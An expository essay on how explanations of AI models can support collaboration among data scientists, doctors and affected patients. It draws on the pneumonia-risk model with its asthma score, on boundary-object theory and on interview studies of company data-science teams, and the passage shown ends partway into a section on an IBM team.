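# Explanation-based collaboration between people of different backgrounds in human-centred AI development

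## The people, the model and the explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods and interfaces to help people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. In this field, an explanation is any account of a model's behaviour that a person receives, such as a chart, rule, example, text or conversation. Many of these methods make most sense to the engineers who build models. A more ambitious proposal is that explanations can support collaboration. The people who build a system, those who know the work it is for and those it affects would look at an explanation, discuss it and act on it together.

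A hospital can use a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. This saves money and avoids exposing low-risk patients to more serious infections in hospital. Researchers pursued this plan in the 1990s, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

Three people are involved with this model. A data scientist (the term here includes machine-learning engineers) built it, trained it on data from past patients and tested it on data from others. A doctor uses it and is a domain expert, a person with deep knowledge of the field in which the model works. A patient is the affected person, someone the system helps to make decisions about. With a different model, the affected person could be a job-seeker or a loan applicant.

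*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a medical decision tool to show how people's needs differ. The tool's developers should be able to monitor its performance and see how to improve it. Doctors have to reconcile its output with their own clinical expectations and justify a recommendation to the patient. Patients need some confidence in that recommendation and may have to explain it to their families. Other medical staff, outside legal agencies and the people whose records were used as training data also have a stake, so dividing people into developers, doctors and patients is a simplification.

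### What "human-centred" means

Human-centred AI development means building AI systems around people's values, needs, knowledge and roles, from first design through to daily use, to strengthen human abilities instead of replacing them. This definition follows Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, but others differ. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, reviewed 109 papers and found that about two in three gave no definition. Those that did most often drew on the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who stresses "amplifying, augmenting, and enhancing human performance". Schmager and colleagues' own definition emphasises understanding both the people involved in a system and the people it affects.

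By that definition, the data scientist, the doctor and the patient should all take part in developing the pneumonia model, because a team cannot build around needs and knowledge it has no access to. The data scientist knows how the model performs on test records but probably not why a ward sends certain patients to intensive care. The doctor knows why, but cannot tell from treating patients which patterns the training algorithm picked up. The patient suffers the consequences of a wrong prediction, and knows how long the breathlessness lasted before anyone called an ambulance.

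Getting people of different backgrounds to work together is harder than the definition suggests. In *Enabling human-centered AI*, Xu and Dainoff (2021) look at a much narrower collaboration, between AI specialists and specialists in human-computer interaction. Even there, they find that the interaction specialists often join a project only after someone else has fixed the requirements, and that the two professions lack a shared language and process. Patients face considerably greater obstacles to taking part.

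Guest (2025) objects to the term itself in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, arguing that all AI involves human cognition, so "human-centred" does not describe a special kind of AI. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some human cognitive labour, and thinks we should ask whether the machine replaces, enhances or displaces that labour. The pneumonia model supports this argument to some extent, since its training records are full of the consequences of doctors' earlier decisions. But the term still has some use, because even if every AI system involves people, it matters which of them help design it.

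### Kinds of explanation

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) sorts explanations by scope. A global explanation covers a model's overall logic. For the pneumonia model, this could be a graph of how predicted risk changes with age across all patients. A local explanation covers a single prediction, for example by giving the reasons for one patient's score.

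A feature attribution assigns each input a share of a prediction. When a model is too complex to read directly, a separate algorithm has to estimate those shares. LIME, one common method, varies the inputs around a single case, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another, measures how much the prediction changes when an input is added to a combination of the others, and averages that change over the possible combinations.

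A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been $3,000 higher. Suresh and colleagues use this example to warn that such an explanation makes the applicant responsible for changing, when the problem may be that the system discriminates against a whole neighbourhood.

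An interpretable-by-design model is one whose workings a person can read without a separate explainer. Examples include small decision trees, short lists of rules, and additive models, which give each input its own score and add the scores up. Caruana and colleagues used an additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer together. On their pneumonia records, it was slightly more accurate than random forests, a standard method that is much harder to read. The feature attribution for such a model is the model's own calculation. For a neural network, a LIME or SHAP attribution is an estimate, and a team has to check its faithfulness (the degree to which it describes what the model does).

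A model that is readable in principle can still take a long time to read. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a second model in the same work, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. For the second model, Caruana and colleagues illustrated each patient's prediction with the six terms that added most to the risk.

None of these types is human-centred in itself. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 design principles from 35 papers and concluded that human-centred explainable AI is a design process, not a technique. A SHAP chart might count as human-centred if a team worked it out with the doctors who will read it, but would not if the team took it straight from a software library.

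### One prediction, three readers

Suppose the pneumonia model is additive, and an elderly patient with asthma comes in. The numbers below are fictional, and a real model would have many more terms.

| Term | Score | Running total (log-odds) | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | about 12% |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | about 23% |
| Asthma | −0.6 | −1.8 | about 14% |

The scores are in log-odds. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a total of zero means an even chance. A total of *s* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). This patient's total is −1.8, which gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or about 14%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.2 and the risk about 23%.

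The asthma term always adds −0.6 to the total score, which multiplies the odds by about 0.55, but the change in percentage risk depends on the patient's other scores. For this patient, the term lowers the risk by about nine percentage points. For someone whose other scores came to zero, it would lower the risk from 50% to about 35%, and for someone at −4.0, from 1.8% to 1.0%.

Deleting the term also differs slightly from imagining the patient without asthma. Caruana and colleagues centre each term so that its scores average zero over the training patients. If patients with asthma get −0.6, everyone else must get a small positive score, so an otherwise identical patient without asthma would have a predicted risk slightly above the 23% obtained by deleting the term. If the hospital set its admission threshold at 20%, the actual patient would be sent home because of the asthma.

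The data scientist would probably start by checking the sum, which is correct. The asthma score is negative because patients in the records who had asthma died less often than otherwise similar patients. If the test patients show the same pattern, the score makes the model more accurate.

The doctor would question the minus sign on the score for asthma, because asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor who knows that hospitals tend to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care may guess that the score reflects the treatment and not the disease, as it did in the real project.

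The patient might take away the 14% figure and the false reassurance that asthma protects against pneumonia. Or the patient might skip the table and ask about going home tonight to a flat where nobody else could call an ambulance, a circumstance the model has no input for.

It would be a mistake to conclude that asthma protects patients. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to read cause and effect into models they can understand. The scores reflect correlations, and some would change if the team added or removed an input and retrained the model. The doctor's guess about intensive care is also a causal claim, but it is based on knowledge from outside the model.

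In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that this sort of divergence arises when engineers hand over their results. Engineers pass on a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given the reasons for a prediction. The people who receive the list want to know why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change under an intervention they could carry out, and whether the data are sound in all the conditions they work in. Paterakis and colleagues base this argument on the literature and project experience, without a controlled comparison. They also leave out patients, since they plan for data scientists, data analysts and domain experts as users.

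### What "different backgrounds" means

Several older schemes place people on a line from novice to expert, and others sort them by role, as creators, operators or consumers of a model. Suresh and colleagues find both approaches too coarse. "Consumer", for example, covers both the doctor and the patient, who are likely to need different explanations. Sorting by role also assumes what people need. If debugging is treated as something that creators do, nobody builds debugging tools for the patients and nurses who may be the first to notice an error.

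Their alternative separates the kind of knowledge a person has from what the knowledge is about. Formal knowledge is codified theory, the sort that people acquire from textbooks over a long education. Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply theory with tools, and people learn it through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge exists only in individuals: memories of particular events, a sense of how one reacts, the values of the culture one grew up in. Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain (here, pneumonia and its treatment) or what Suresh and colleagues call the milieu, the wider physical and social setting in which people encounter the system. For the pneumonia model the nine combinations might look like this:

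| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine learning** | The mathematics of additive models | Training and testing a model with standard software | A feel for which settings tend to work |
| **Data domain** | The physiology of pneumonia | Reading a chest X-ray | Having treated pneumonia, or had it |
| **Milieu** | Research on unequal access to hospital care | Everyday familiarity with automated systems | Living alone; distrust after an earlier misdiagnosis |

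Two people's backgrounds differ to the extent that they hold different kinds of knowledge about machine learning, the data domain or the milieu. A job title is only a clue to this knowledge. A patient, for example, gains personal knowledge of the data domain by reading up on an illness and connecting it with their own symptoms.

To test the scheme, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two coders per paper, and found every combination in more than one paper. They had drawn up the categories partly from the same literature, which weakens this support for the scheme. The uneven counts are more interesting, with instrumental knowledge of machine learning appearing in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the milieu in only four. Twenty-one papers dealt with debugging or improving a model, while only seven dealt with contesting a decision. Work on contesting decisions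 mostly made the legal case for a right to contest, without building anything to help people do so.

The grid describes a doctor who also builds models in more detail than role labels do. Some people have both kinds of training. Greg Cooper and Eric Horvitz, whom Caruana and colleagues thank for help with their data and models, each hold a medical degree and a doctorate. Role labels would class a doctor who builds models as both a creator and a consumer. In the grid, this doctor has formal and instrumental knowledge of both machine learning and medicine, and could connect the minus sign on asthma with intensive care without asking a colleague. A doctor who left the wards for a laboratory ten years ago would still know the theory, but might not know how this hospital now treats asthma. Nor would the doctor know from either degree that the patient lives alone. A person with double training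 can therefore shorten the conversation between data scientists and doctors, but cannot stand in for the patient.

The test also shows that the grid has no place to record whether a person can link two cells, which is what makes this doctor useful. A cardiologist who took a programming course and one who has spent years correcting clinical models could fall in the same cells. Suresh and colleagues fault older schemes for overlooking how expertise carries over from one context to another, but their own scheme leaves this mostly as a question for designers. They also concede that expertise depends partly on persuading others that one has it, which their framework does not cover. For example, the patient may know more than anyone about the flat and the missing ambulance call, but the doctor and the data scientist may still not think to ask.

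## What makes an explanation shared

A data scientist, a doctor and a patient might ask each other better questions if they all saw the same explanation. But an explanation can be shared in several senses, and evidence that it is shared in one sense is often no evidence that it is shared in another.

### Three claims about sharing

Some claim that one artefact (anything people make and use in their work, such as a chart, form or sketch) can serve every group. On this view, all three people would look at the table of scores for the elderly patient with asthma, and each would find what they need.

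A more modest claim is that several presentations can draw on the same evidence. The data scientist gets the table, the doctor gets a note about the pattern in past records, and the patient gets a spoken account in plain words. All three come from the same calculation, so they should not contradict one another, but only the data scientist sees the numbers. Someone has to choose what each group receives, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) points out that such choices affect who gets to understand a system and what kind of knowledge counts.

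Other writers treat explaining as a continuing exchange that helps people understand each other. The doctor asks about the minus sign, the data scientist checks the records, the doctor mentions intensive care, and the data scientist returns to the records with a better question. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, observe that researchers eagerly adopted the finding that people like contrastive explanations ("why this and not that?"), but paid much less attention to people's wish for something like a dialogue. However, they mean a dialogue between a person and an AI system, so a doctor could discuss the asthma score at length with a chatbot without ever speaking to the data scientist or the patient.

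More exchange is not always better. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that unstructured interactive explanations can overwhelm or mislead people, partly because the order in which people see explanations affects how they interpret them.

These claims need different evidence. Three groups might all like the same chart without knowing how the others understood it. And if a team had a productive argument over a confusing chart, the benefit might have come from the argument rather than the chart.

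### Boundary objects

Researchers who think one artefact can serve several groups usually borrow an idea from the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, which Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, needed many well-documented animals to study how the environment shapes evolution. To get them, he relied on amateur collectors who wanted to preserve California's nature, trappers who wanted money, and a university administration that wanted prestige.

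Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, asked how people who wanted different things from a research museum built a successful one together. Part of their answer is the boundary object, which several groups use in their own ways but all recognise as the same thing. Its structure is loose when the groups share it and tighter when a single group works with it.

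Maps of California are a clear example. The collectors' maps looked like ordinary road maps and emphasised campsites, trails and places to collect. The biologists' maps were filled with shaded "life zones", an abstract ecological concept. Both had the same outline of the state, so the two groups could refer to the same places without learning each other's way of seeing them.

Star and Griesemer call this type "coincident boundaries" and describe three more, but they don't consider the list complete. A repository is an ordered collection, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group takes what it wants. An ideal type is a description vague enough to be useful everywhere, such as the concept of a species, which matches no individual animal exactly. A standardised form collects the same information from people who work far apart.

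The less famous part of Star and Griesemer's answer is that Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions on how to label, preserve and record each animal. The instructions didn't explain why, and collectors could follow them without knowing any ecological theory. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". But Grinnell could not ask for too much, because the collectors were doing this for pleasure and the trappers already resented the extra care. Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

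Star and Griesemer conclude from this that people can cooperate without consensus. They do not claim that cooperation is always so amicable, since a powerful group can also impose its own version of things or silence the others. They also admit that they cover the director and the sponsor in far more detail than the collectors. Their account does not show whether the trappers thought they had got a fair deal, and this gap matters when someone applies the idea to patients.

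Star later worried about how people were using the concept, and *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010) lists three components from the original work: groups can interpret the object differently, its structure comes from their information needs and working arrangements, and they move back and forth between a loose common version and more tailored ones. Most later writers had concentrated on the first, which makes the concept nearly empty because almost anything means different things to different people. If a doctor and a data scientist read a chart differently, it is a boundary object only if they also need it for work they do together, adapt it for their own work and bring something back to the common version.

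In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, Star adds that administrators and regulators often try to control this back-and-forth and make the loose and tailored versions equivalent. A hospital's legal department might do this by approving one wording of the pneumonia explanation and forbidding doctors to rephrase it.

Rahlmeier and Hopf (2024), in *Bridging Fields of Practice*, apply the concept more strictly. They interviewed members of six company data science projects and began with more than 80 candidate objects. They kept the 54 that people used across groups and dropped those that only one person made and used or that were too rigid to adapt.

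### Artefacts for unsettled meanings

Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, also studied a museum, but a less orderly project. Over more than a year, Lee spent over 200 hours with a team designing a travelling exhibition about wild and domestic dogs. The curators wrote a long text that they considered the plan for the exhibition. The educators used it as source material for a much shorter plan, and one curator was stunned to find that whole concepts had changed or disappeared. A designer then drew maps of the exhibition's ideas, partly to give the curators another way to influence its content.

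People used these documents to argue about what the exhibition would present and who would decide, rather than simply passing them between groups that already knew what to do with them. Lee calls such things boundary negotiating artefacts and distinguishes five kinds by how people use them. A SHAP chart could be any of the five. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Kind of artefact | How people use it | A SHAP chart used this way |
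|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | To work something out privately | A data scientist plots it to look for errors |
| Inclusion | To propose an idea to other groups | The data scientist shows it to doctors to argue for dropping an input |
| Compilation | To align two groups long enough to pass on information | A doctor and a data scientist rewrite its labels together |
| Structuring | To set an order and direct other people's work | A manager has the team review inputs in the chart's order |
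| Borrowed | To serve a purpose its makers did not foresee | A nurse copies the top five inputs into a checklist |

The most useful case for classifying the chart is a table that Lee found hard to classify. An exhibit designer, whom Lee calls Angela, made it to show the graphic artists which pictures went with which labels. The table came very close to being a boundary object, but Lee decided it wasn't one because Angela had to invent column names while making it and then explain to the artists how to read it.

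By that test, a SHAP chart is a boundary negotiating artefact in most mixed teams. The software draws it in a standard form, but only the data scientists know the standard. Doctors seeing it for the first time need someone to explain the baseline, the units of the bars, and why a bar that lowers the score for asthma does not mean that asthma is harmless. The input names may be column headings that a programmer typed years ago. If a doctor objects to a bar, the team may have no agreed way to respond.

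Lee cites earlier research showing the same problem at a semiconductor equipment manufacturer. The engineers found their own drawings clear, but the assemblers found them abstract and ambiguous until someone talked them through a drawing or showed them a physical part.

A chart's status can change even if its appearance stays the same. Lee suggests that boundary negotiating artefacts may be predecessors of boundary objects, which may belong mainly to fairly routine or simple projects. If doctors and data scientists had gone through the same chart every Monday for two years, with a rule for reporting strange scores, it would probably count as a boundary object for them, but it would still not be one for a patient. In practice, a team can send a boundary object round by email but has to meet to discuss a boundary negotiating artefact.

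### Common ground

After two years of Monday meetings, the doctors and data scientists would have a good deal of common ground, meaning things that everyone in a group knows and knows that the others know. The doctor's knowledge that asthma patients go straight to intensive care becomes common ground only when the data scientist knows it too and each can rely on the other to bear it in mind.

For *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations* (2019), Mao, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 data scientists and six biomedical scientists about 26 projects. They distinguish two kinds of common ground. Content common ground is a shared understanding of the subject: what the research question is and what the data mean. Process common ground is a shared understanding of how to work together, including the rules, procedures and timing.

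The teams' questions often changed during a project. In Mao and colleagues' list of projects, 22 of the 26 teams set out to answer a question they already had, and 13 of those 22 ended up looking for a new question, either instead or as well. One team began by asking what addiction is, moved on to overdose, abuse and dependence, and finally focused on morphine. In a project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the biomedical scientists wanted to plan treatment resources. The data scientists turned this into predicting how long patients would survive. Then the biomedical scientists raised more questions about types and stages of the disease, and one data scientist felt "lost" about which model to build.

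Mao and colleagues think it helps scientific discovery when content common ground breaks down, as long as process common ground is growing, so they don't recommend fixing the question at the start. In the asthma score example, a team that had agreed that the model was sound would lose that agreement when the doctor objected to the minus sign. The objection improves the model if everyone knows who will check the records and when they will report back, but it may only cause bad feeling if nobody knows.

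The interviews are stronger evidence for the observation about changing questions than for the remedy. The interviewees described their changes of direction in detail, but the idea that process common ground steadily grows draws heavily on earlier studies of small teams planning for emergencies. Mao and colleagues call their finding preliminary and want researchers to measure both kinds of common ground directly. All their interviewees worked in the United States, and most were data scientists.

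Even asking people to agree on a process can discourage them from taking part. One biomedical scientist helped to run large data competitions, and in one of them the organisers required every team to use Python and a fixed format for documentation. Participation fell, and the organisers never tried it again. Grinnell faced a similar problem because he had to keep the collectors happy.

Another biomedical scientist wanted a written account of how the data scientists had prepared the data and which other methods they had considered. None of this appears on a SHAP chart, which shows only how the finished model uses its inputs. A doctor may need to know why the team left out an input before they can make much sense of a chart of the remaining ones.

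### The argument for a shared medium

The proposal that explanations can connect people of different backgrounds rests on four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. Each group can read it.
3. Their readings connect, so that what one group notices matters to what another is doing.
4. Someone can act on the result.

If all four are true, a team can find and correct faults that none of its members would have dealt with alone. In the pneumonia project, the asthma score was faithful and a doctor could read it. The data scientist learned from the doctor's objection what to look for, and the team could change the model or decide not to use it.

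Some philosophers and designers would reject the premise about faithfulness. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) draw on agential realism, a philosophy in which things take on definite properties only through their relations with one another. They suggest that explanations might not already exist inside a model, ready to be extracted. If so, it is unclear what an explanation should be faithful to. But the asthma term adds −0.6 to the score regardless of who is asking, and anyone who told the doctor or the patient that it raised the score would be wrong. The situation does affect which of the many true statements about the model answers a person's question. This reply works best for models that people can read directly. For a neural network, there may be no single correct set of shares for LIME or SHAP to recover.

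A rough explanation can be good enough if it is rough because it leaves things out. The collectors and biologists at Star and Griesemer's museum managed very well with the concept of a species, which fits no animal exactly. But if a chart had wrongly shown the model treating asthma as raising the risk, it would have looked sensible to the doctor, who would have had no reason to object, and the fault would have stayed in the model.

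Giving each group the same chart does not make them equally able to judge it. The data scientist knows what the chart leaves out and how unstable some of the scores are. The doctor may not, and may defer to the data scientist or trust the chart too much. Supporters can answer that nobody has to read the whole chart. Grinnell's collectors filled in their labels correctly without knowing what the biologists would do with them, and a doctor can spot a wrong sign without understanding log-odds. This is a good answer for people contributing to a model, but a much weaker one for a patient who wants to challenge a decision and has to know whether the chart is a fair account of it.

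The premise that the readings connect, as people usually state it, seems to me the weakest. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a developer and a regulator who both read a feature attribution carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. They disagree because they came with different questions. Similarly, the table of scores for the patient with asthma can fully answer the data scientist's question without answering the patient's at all.

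People can connect their readings without asking the same question. The answer to the doctor's question about asthma deaths involves intensive care, and that should change what the data scientist thinks of a score that passed every test. *Explanation for Whom?* goes further and proposes a record that gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about the same decision and shows where the answers diverge. In the pneumonia case, the record would at least include the patient's question about going home, even if the answer was that the model has no information about who else lives there.

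Finally, a group can fully understand a fault and still be unable to fix it. The patient may understand that the model ignores whether someone lives alone, but cannot add that input. The person who notices a fault need not be the one who corrects it, as long as there is a reliable way to report it to someone who can. The doctor can overrule the recommendation that evening, and the data scientist can retrain the model later, but the patient depends on the doctor to listen. Whether such ways of reporting faults exist depends on the hospital, and a better chart will not create them.

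### Explaining machine learning to people with diabetes

Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Explanations as Boundary Objects*, looked at what happens when AI researchers explain their field to affected people. The setting was a project to design machine-learning tools for managing type 1 diabetes, in which people with the condition worked alongside AI researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction. After a workshop on machine learning, Ayobi and colleagues interviewed eight people with diabetes, three interaction researchers and three AI researchers. (They report 18 interviews in all, but the people they list come to 14.)

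The AI researchers used three kinds of explanation. For anomaly detection, in which software picks out unusual values, they showed a graph of blood glucose over time above a second graph that marked four anomalies. The participants were used to such graphs and wanted to know more about the person whose data it was. One said that the "why" was just as important, because without it nobody could tell how to tackle the anomalies. Others pointed out that a high reading may not be anomalous once you know its cause, and preferred charts that let them dismiss false alarms.

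For reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, the researchers used the analogy of training a dog with cookies. One participant was baffled at first but understood it after someone explained it. Another, a dog owner, was amused by the choice of treat and said that "cookies are not a reward for us diabetics." A third could not see how an app could want a reward, so the analogy had wrongly suggested that the software has desires.

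The researchers also showed a well-known video of software agents that learn to play hide-and-seek and invent strategies such as blocking doors. Everyone found it memorable, but some could not see how it related to managing diabetes.

The most interesting result came from a participant who extended the researchers' dog analogy. This person reasoned that a dog can learn the wrong lesson, so software might find a pattern that its user does not want it to learn, and there should be some way to tell it to stop. An affected person had adapted the analogy to daily life with diabetes and drawn a design requirement from it. This is close to the movement between common and local use that Star had in mind.

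Ayobi and colleagues class all these explanations as boundary objects of the ideal type, and say that a good one balances robustness (being correct and usable in different settings) with plasticity (adapting to people's experience and needs). This classification is too generous by Lee's test, because at least one participant needed further explanation before the dog analogy made sense, and some never found a use for the video in diabetes care. These explanations look more like artefacts the group was still using to negotiate what machine learning could do for it.

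Participants said they understood machine learning better afterwards, and that some understanding mattered for trusting the design process. But Ayobi and colleagues did not set out to test whether the explanations worked, and some of the interviewees were also authors. The workshop also covered machine learning only in general terms, and knowing how a dog learns tricks does not explain why a particular app predicted low blood sugar. When participants sketched features that would predict glucose levels, the AI researchers stressed that a false prediction could be fatal.

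### Designing explanations for joint decisions

Most research on explanations has asked whether an individual understands or trusts a system. *It's Not Just for Trust* (2026), on clinical decision-making, argues that this focus has drawn attention away from how explanations could help people communicate and make decisions together. *AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026), a paper for the human-centred explainable AI workshop at CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, makes a similar criticism and bases a programme for design on it.

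The paper starts from the fact that a high-stakes decision passes between people with unequal knowledge, authority and stakes. Designers usually make an explanation for one of these groups at a time. Each explanation may work on its own, but its meaning can still get lost when, for example, a doctor has to pass it on to a patient. Drawing on research into teams and language and a case study of how people communicate a diagnosis, the paper concludes that the wording of an explanation is a basic design decision.

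Wording matters because people can agree on a statement but understand it differently. In the pneumonia example, the data scientist and the doctor can both say "the risk is 14%". The data scientist means an estimate based on what happened to similar patients under the treatment they received, which for many patients with asthma included intensive care. The doctor can take it to mean the danger without that treatment, which is what they need to know when deciding whether to send someone home.

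The paper recommends that the groups develop a vocabulary together, negotiate explanations over several rounds, and continue to govern the results. In the hospital, they might agree to say "risk with usual hospital care", try the phrase out on patients, and make someone responsible for revising it when admission practice changes. The paper also proposes ways to measure how well an explanation carries meaning between groups, rather than how well each person understands it.

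The paper describes explanation design as building consensus, whereas Star and Griesemer introduced boundary objects, the theory in the paper's title, to show how people cooperate without it. With its repeated rounds of negotiation, the programme is arguably closer to Lee than to Star and Griesemer. Vocabulary and governance could also turn into the official standardisation that Star warned about. A sensible compromise would be to insist on consensus only where a misunderstanding could hurt someone. The doctor and the data scientist must mean the same thing by "risk", but they can disagree about whether the model is interesting or what it is mainly for.

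El Oualidi and Assar (2026), in *eXplainability Design Canvas (XDC)*, introduce the shared object at an earlier stage. They argue that organisations, as well as algorithms, make AI systems opaque, and that organisations have to design for explainability. Their canvas is a visual tool with a fixed framework in which people from different parts of an organisation write down what they each need explained. For the pneumonia model, the doctors could ask for a warning wherever treatment might have distorted a score, and the data scientists could ask for a way to trace a complaint to a particular input. The team would then have these requirements in writing before it designed any charts.

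El Oualidi and Assar call explainability, as the canvas presents it, a boundary object. Following earlier research, Rahlmeier and Hopf distinguish objects that someone designates as boundary objects from objects that become boundary objects because people from different fields use them. When it is first designed, a canvas can only be the designated kind. It would become the other kind if the doctors and data scientists kept returning to it, changed it when their needs changed, and used it to settle disputes. The canvas would include the patient's needs only if someone in the organisation invited the patient or thought to ask about them.

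## How company teams use explanations with one another

Most of what researchers know about explanations inside companies comes from asking data scientists. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare, transport and social media. Seventeen described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The others were two software engineers, two product managers and a user-experience researcher. All 22 had to discuss models with people outside data science.

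### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues sort the people involved with a model into three roles. Model builders design, train and test it. Model breakers check that it behaves sensibly and tell the builders what to fix. Breakers include domain experts, product managers, and auditors who check that the model is legal, and they don't need to know much about machine learning. Model consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the model's output in their work. One person can have several roles. The doctor who questioned the asthma score would be a breaker during development and a consumer on the ward.

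The consumers in this scheme are professionals who make decisions with the model's help, and they often work for the same company as the builders. The scheme has no role for the patient, and a loan applicant appears in the study only as a customer to whom a bank representative must give a reason.

### From first idea to daily use

The interviewees worked on interpretability (making a model understandable) before they had a model. In the first stage, conception, they chose inputs together with people who knew the business. One data scientist in finance would ask these colleagues what they thought drove the outcome, then go through the list of available variables with them. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors also wrote a "model white paper" that explained what each input meant and why using it was legally safe. A data engineer at a major bank found that compliance staff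 who had helped design the inputs trusted the model more readily when validating it.

In the second stage, building and validation, builders and breakers assembled test cases where they knew what a sensible model should do. Builders also ranked the inputs by importance. One consultant found the top few rather banal and looked around the fifth or sixth for something new that the business might be able to influence. The teams also constantly compared versions of a model, but had no established method for doing so.

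LIME and SHAP could help when a model behaved oddly on a test case. Many interviewees had tried them, but their feedback was mostly uneasy. The same data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the inputs he used and with the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. LIME varies each case at random, so a new seed can change the reasons it gives for a credit rejection even if the model stays the same. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he still regarded them as estimates and would not say that they were good enough. His caution was justified because consistent results can still be wrong.

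In hospitals, this stage involved many meetings. A physician who worked on models of death and deterioration described a round of feedback about every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again". He worried most about "catastrophic misclassification", such as an error that leads staff to leave a critically ill patient untreated. A high average accuracy can hide such errors.

A data scientist at another healthcare company learned that doctors had no use for a list of the model's ten most important inputs. The doctors named five things they always look at and wanted to see those next to the prediction. It took several discussions to agree on what to show. The doctors got a display they could use, but those five things may not be the ones that mattered most to the prediction, so the display could hide what the model relied on.

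The third stage covers deployment, maintenance and use. The head of AI at a bank said that representatives need explanations for two reasons. They have to give rejected customers a reason, which the law in many countries requires. They also want to grant more loans, so they look for changes that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Sales staff were often more curious about a rejection than the customer was. A counterfactual explanation, which identifies such changes, could therefore help a wrongly refused applicant, but it could also help a salesperson get a weak application past the model.

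Doctors who used a model for lung cancer operations almost always wanted an explanation of its prediction. The physician who feared catastrophic errors at first hesitated to show explanations in hospitals because people might read cause and effect into them. He changed his mind when he saw that doctors understand that correcting a patient's heart rate does not cure the underlying disease, though heart rate is an easier case than the asthma score.

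### Comparing what people expect

Hong and colleagues conclude from these accounts that interpretability is cooperative, because people in different roles pool what they know. They also conclude that it continues for as long as the model is in use, depends on context, and involves comparing mental models.

A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Earlier research mostly compared one user's mental model with the software. In a company, a doctor and a data scientist have different mental models of pneumonia, and the data scientist also has an idea of what the doctor thinks.

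The machine learning team at an internet company asked people how an input ought to affect the result and built their answers into the model as constraints. For example, the team could guarantee that a higher grade average or law-school test score would never count against anyone. People can compare a guarantee like this with their own expectations without reading a chart. If a constraint made the model much less accurate, though, the expectation might be wrong, and the head of machine learning had no good tools for finding out why.

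The consultant who looked at the fifth and sixth inputs spoke of clients' "superstition", by which he meant that most of their expectations were true but some were folk wisdom. When a model and a person disagreed, the data scientist often judged which of them was wrong. This gives the data scientist a lot of power over a comparison that is supposed to be mutual. In the pneumonia project, a data scientist who trusted the test results could have dismissed the doctor's objection as superstition.

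### Winning trust inside the company

Almost everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed talked about the need to trust a model, and for many, persuading colleagues often came first. The data scientist who disliked LIME had worked for years to win over the legal, compliance and fair-lending staff who oversaw his models. He gave them plots and other information they could pass on to their own superiors. As they came to trust him, he gained more freedom over which types of model he could use and how closely he had to monitor them.

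This was good for him, but it does not show that the models deserved the trust. A few interviewees implied that people found it reassuring to have an explanation, whatever it contained. The user-experience researcher worried that people who see their colleagues rushing ahead with AI will build on it without checking and end up with "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". If an auditor accepts less monitoring because the charts are convincing, the company loses one way of finding errors in them.

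Explanations matter less in some companies. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), based on 17 interviews, reports that explanations were of limited use and that practitioners tended to leave responsibility to domain experts and users. The difference may come partly from recruitment, because Hong and colleagues looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate their results.

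Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not hear from every role they describe. Apart from the physician, who was himself building models, domain experts appear mainly in data scientists' recollections, and affected people were not interviewed. A data scientist may remember that the doctors were eventually satisfied when they had only stopped asking questions. *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) partly addresses this problem by reporting interviews with both data scientists and the subject experts who have to work with their models.

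### What breaks down between teams

*How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) studies an IBM group that builds AI for the company's other product teams. The researchers interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant over ten sessions. In six of these, they went through materials the interviewees had made to explain their work, such as slide decks, documentation and code repositories, because people recall their work more reliably with the actual materials in front of them.

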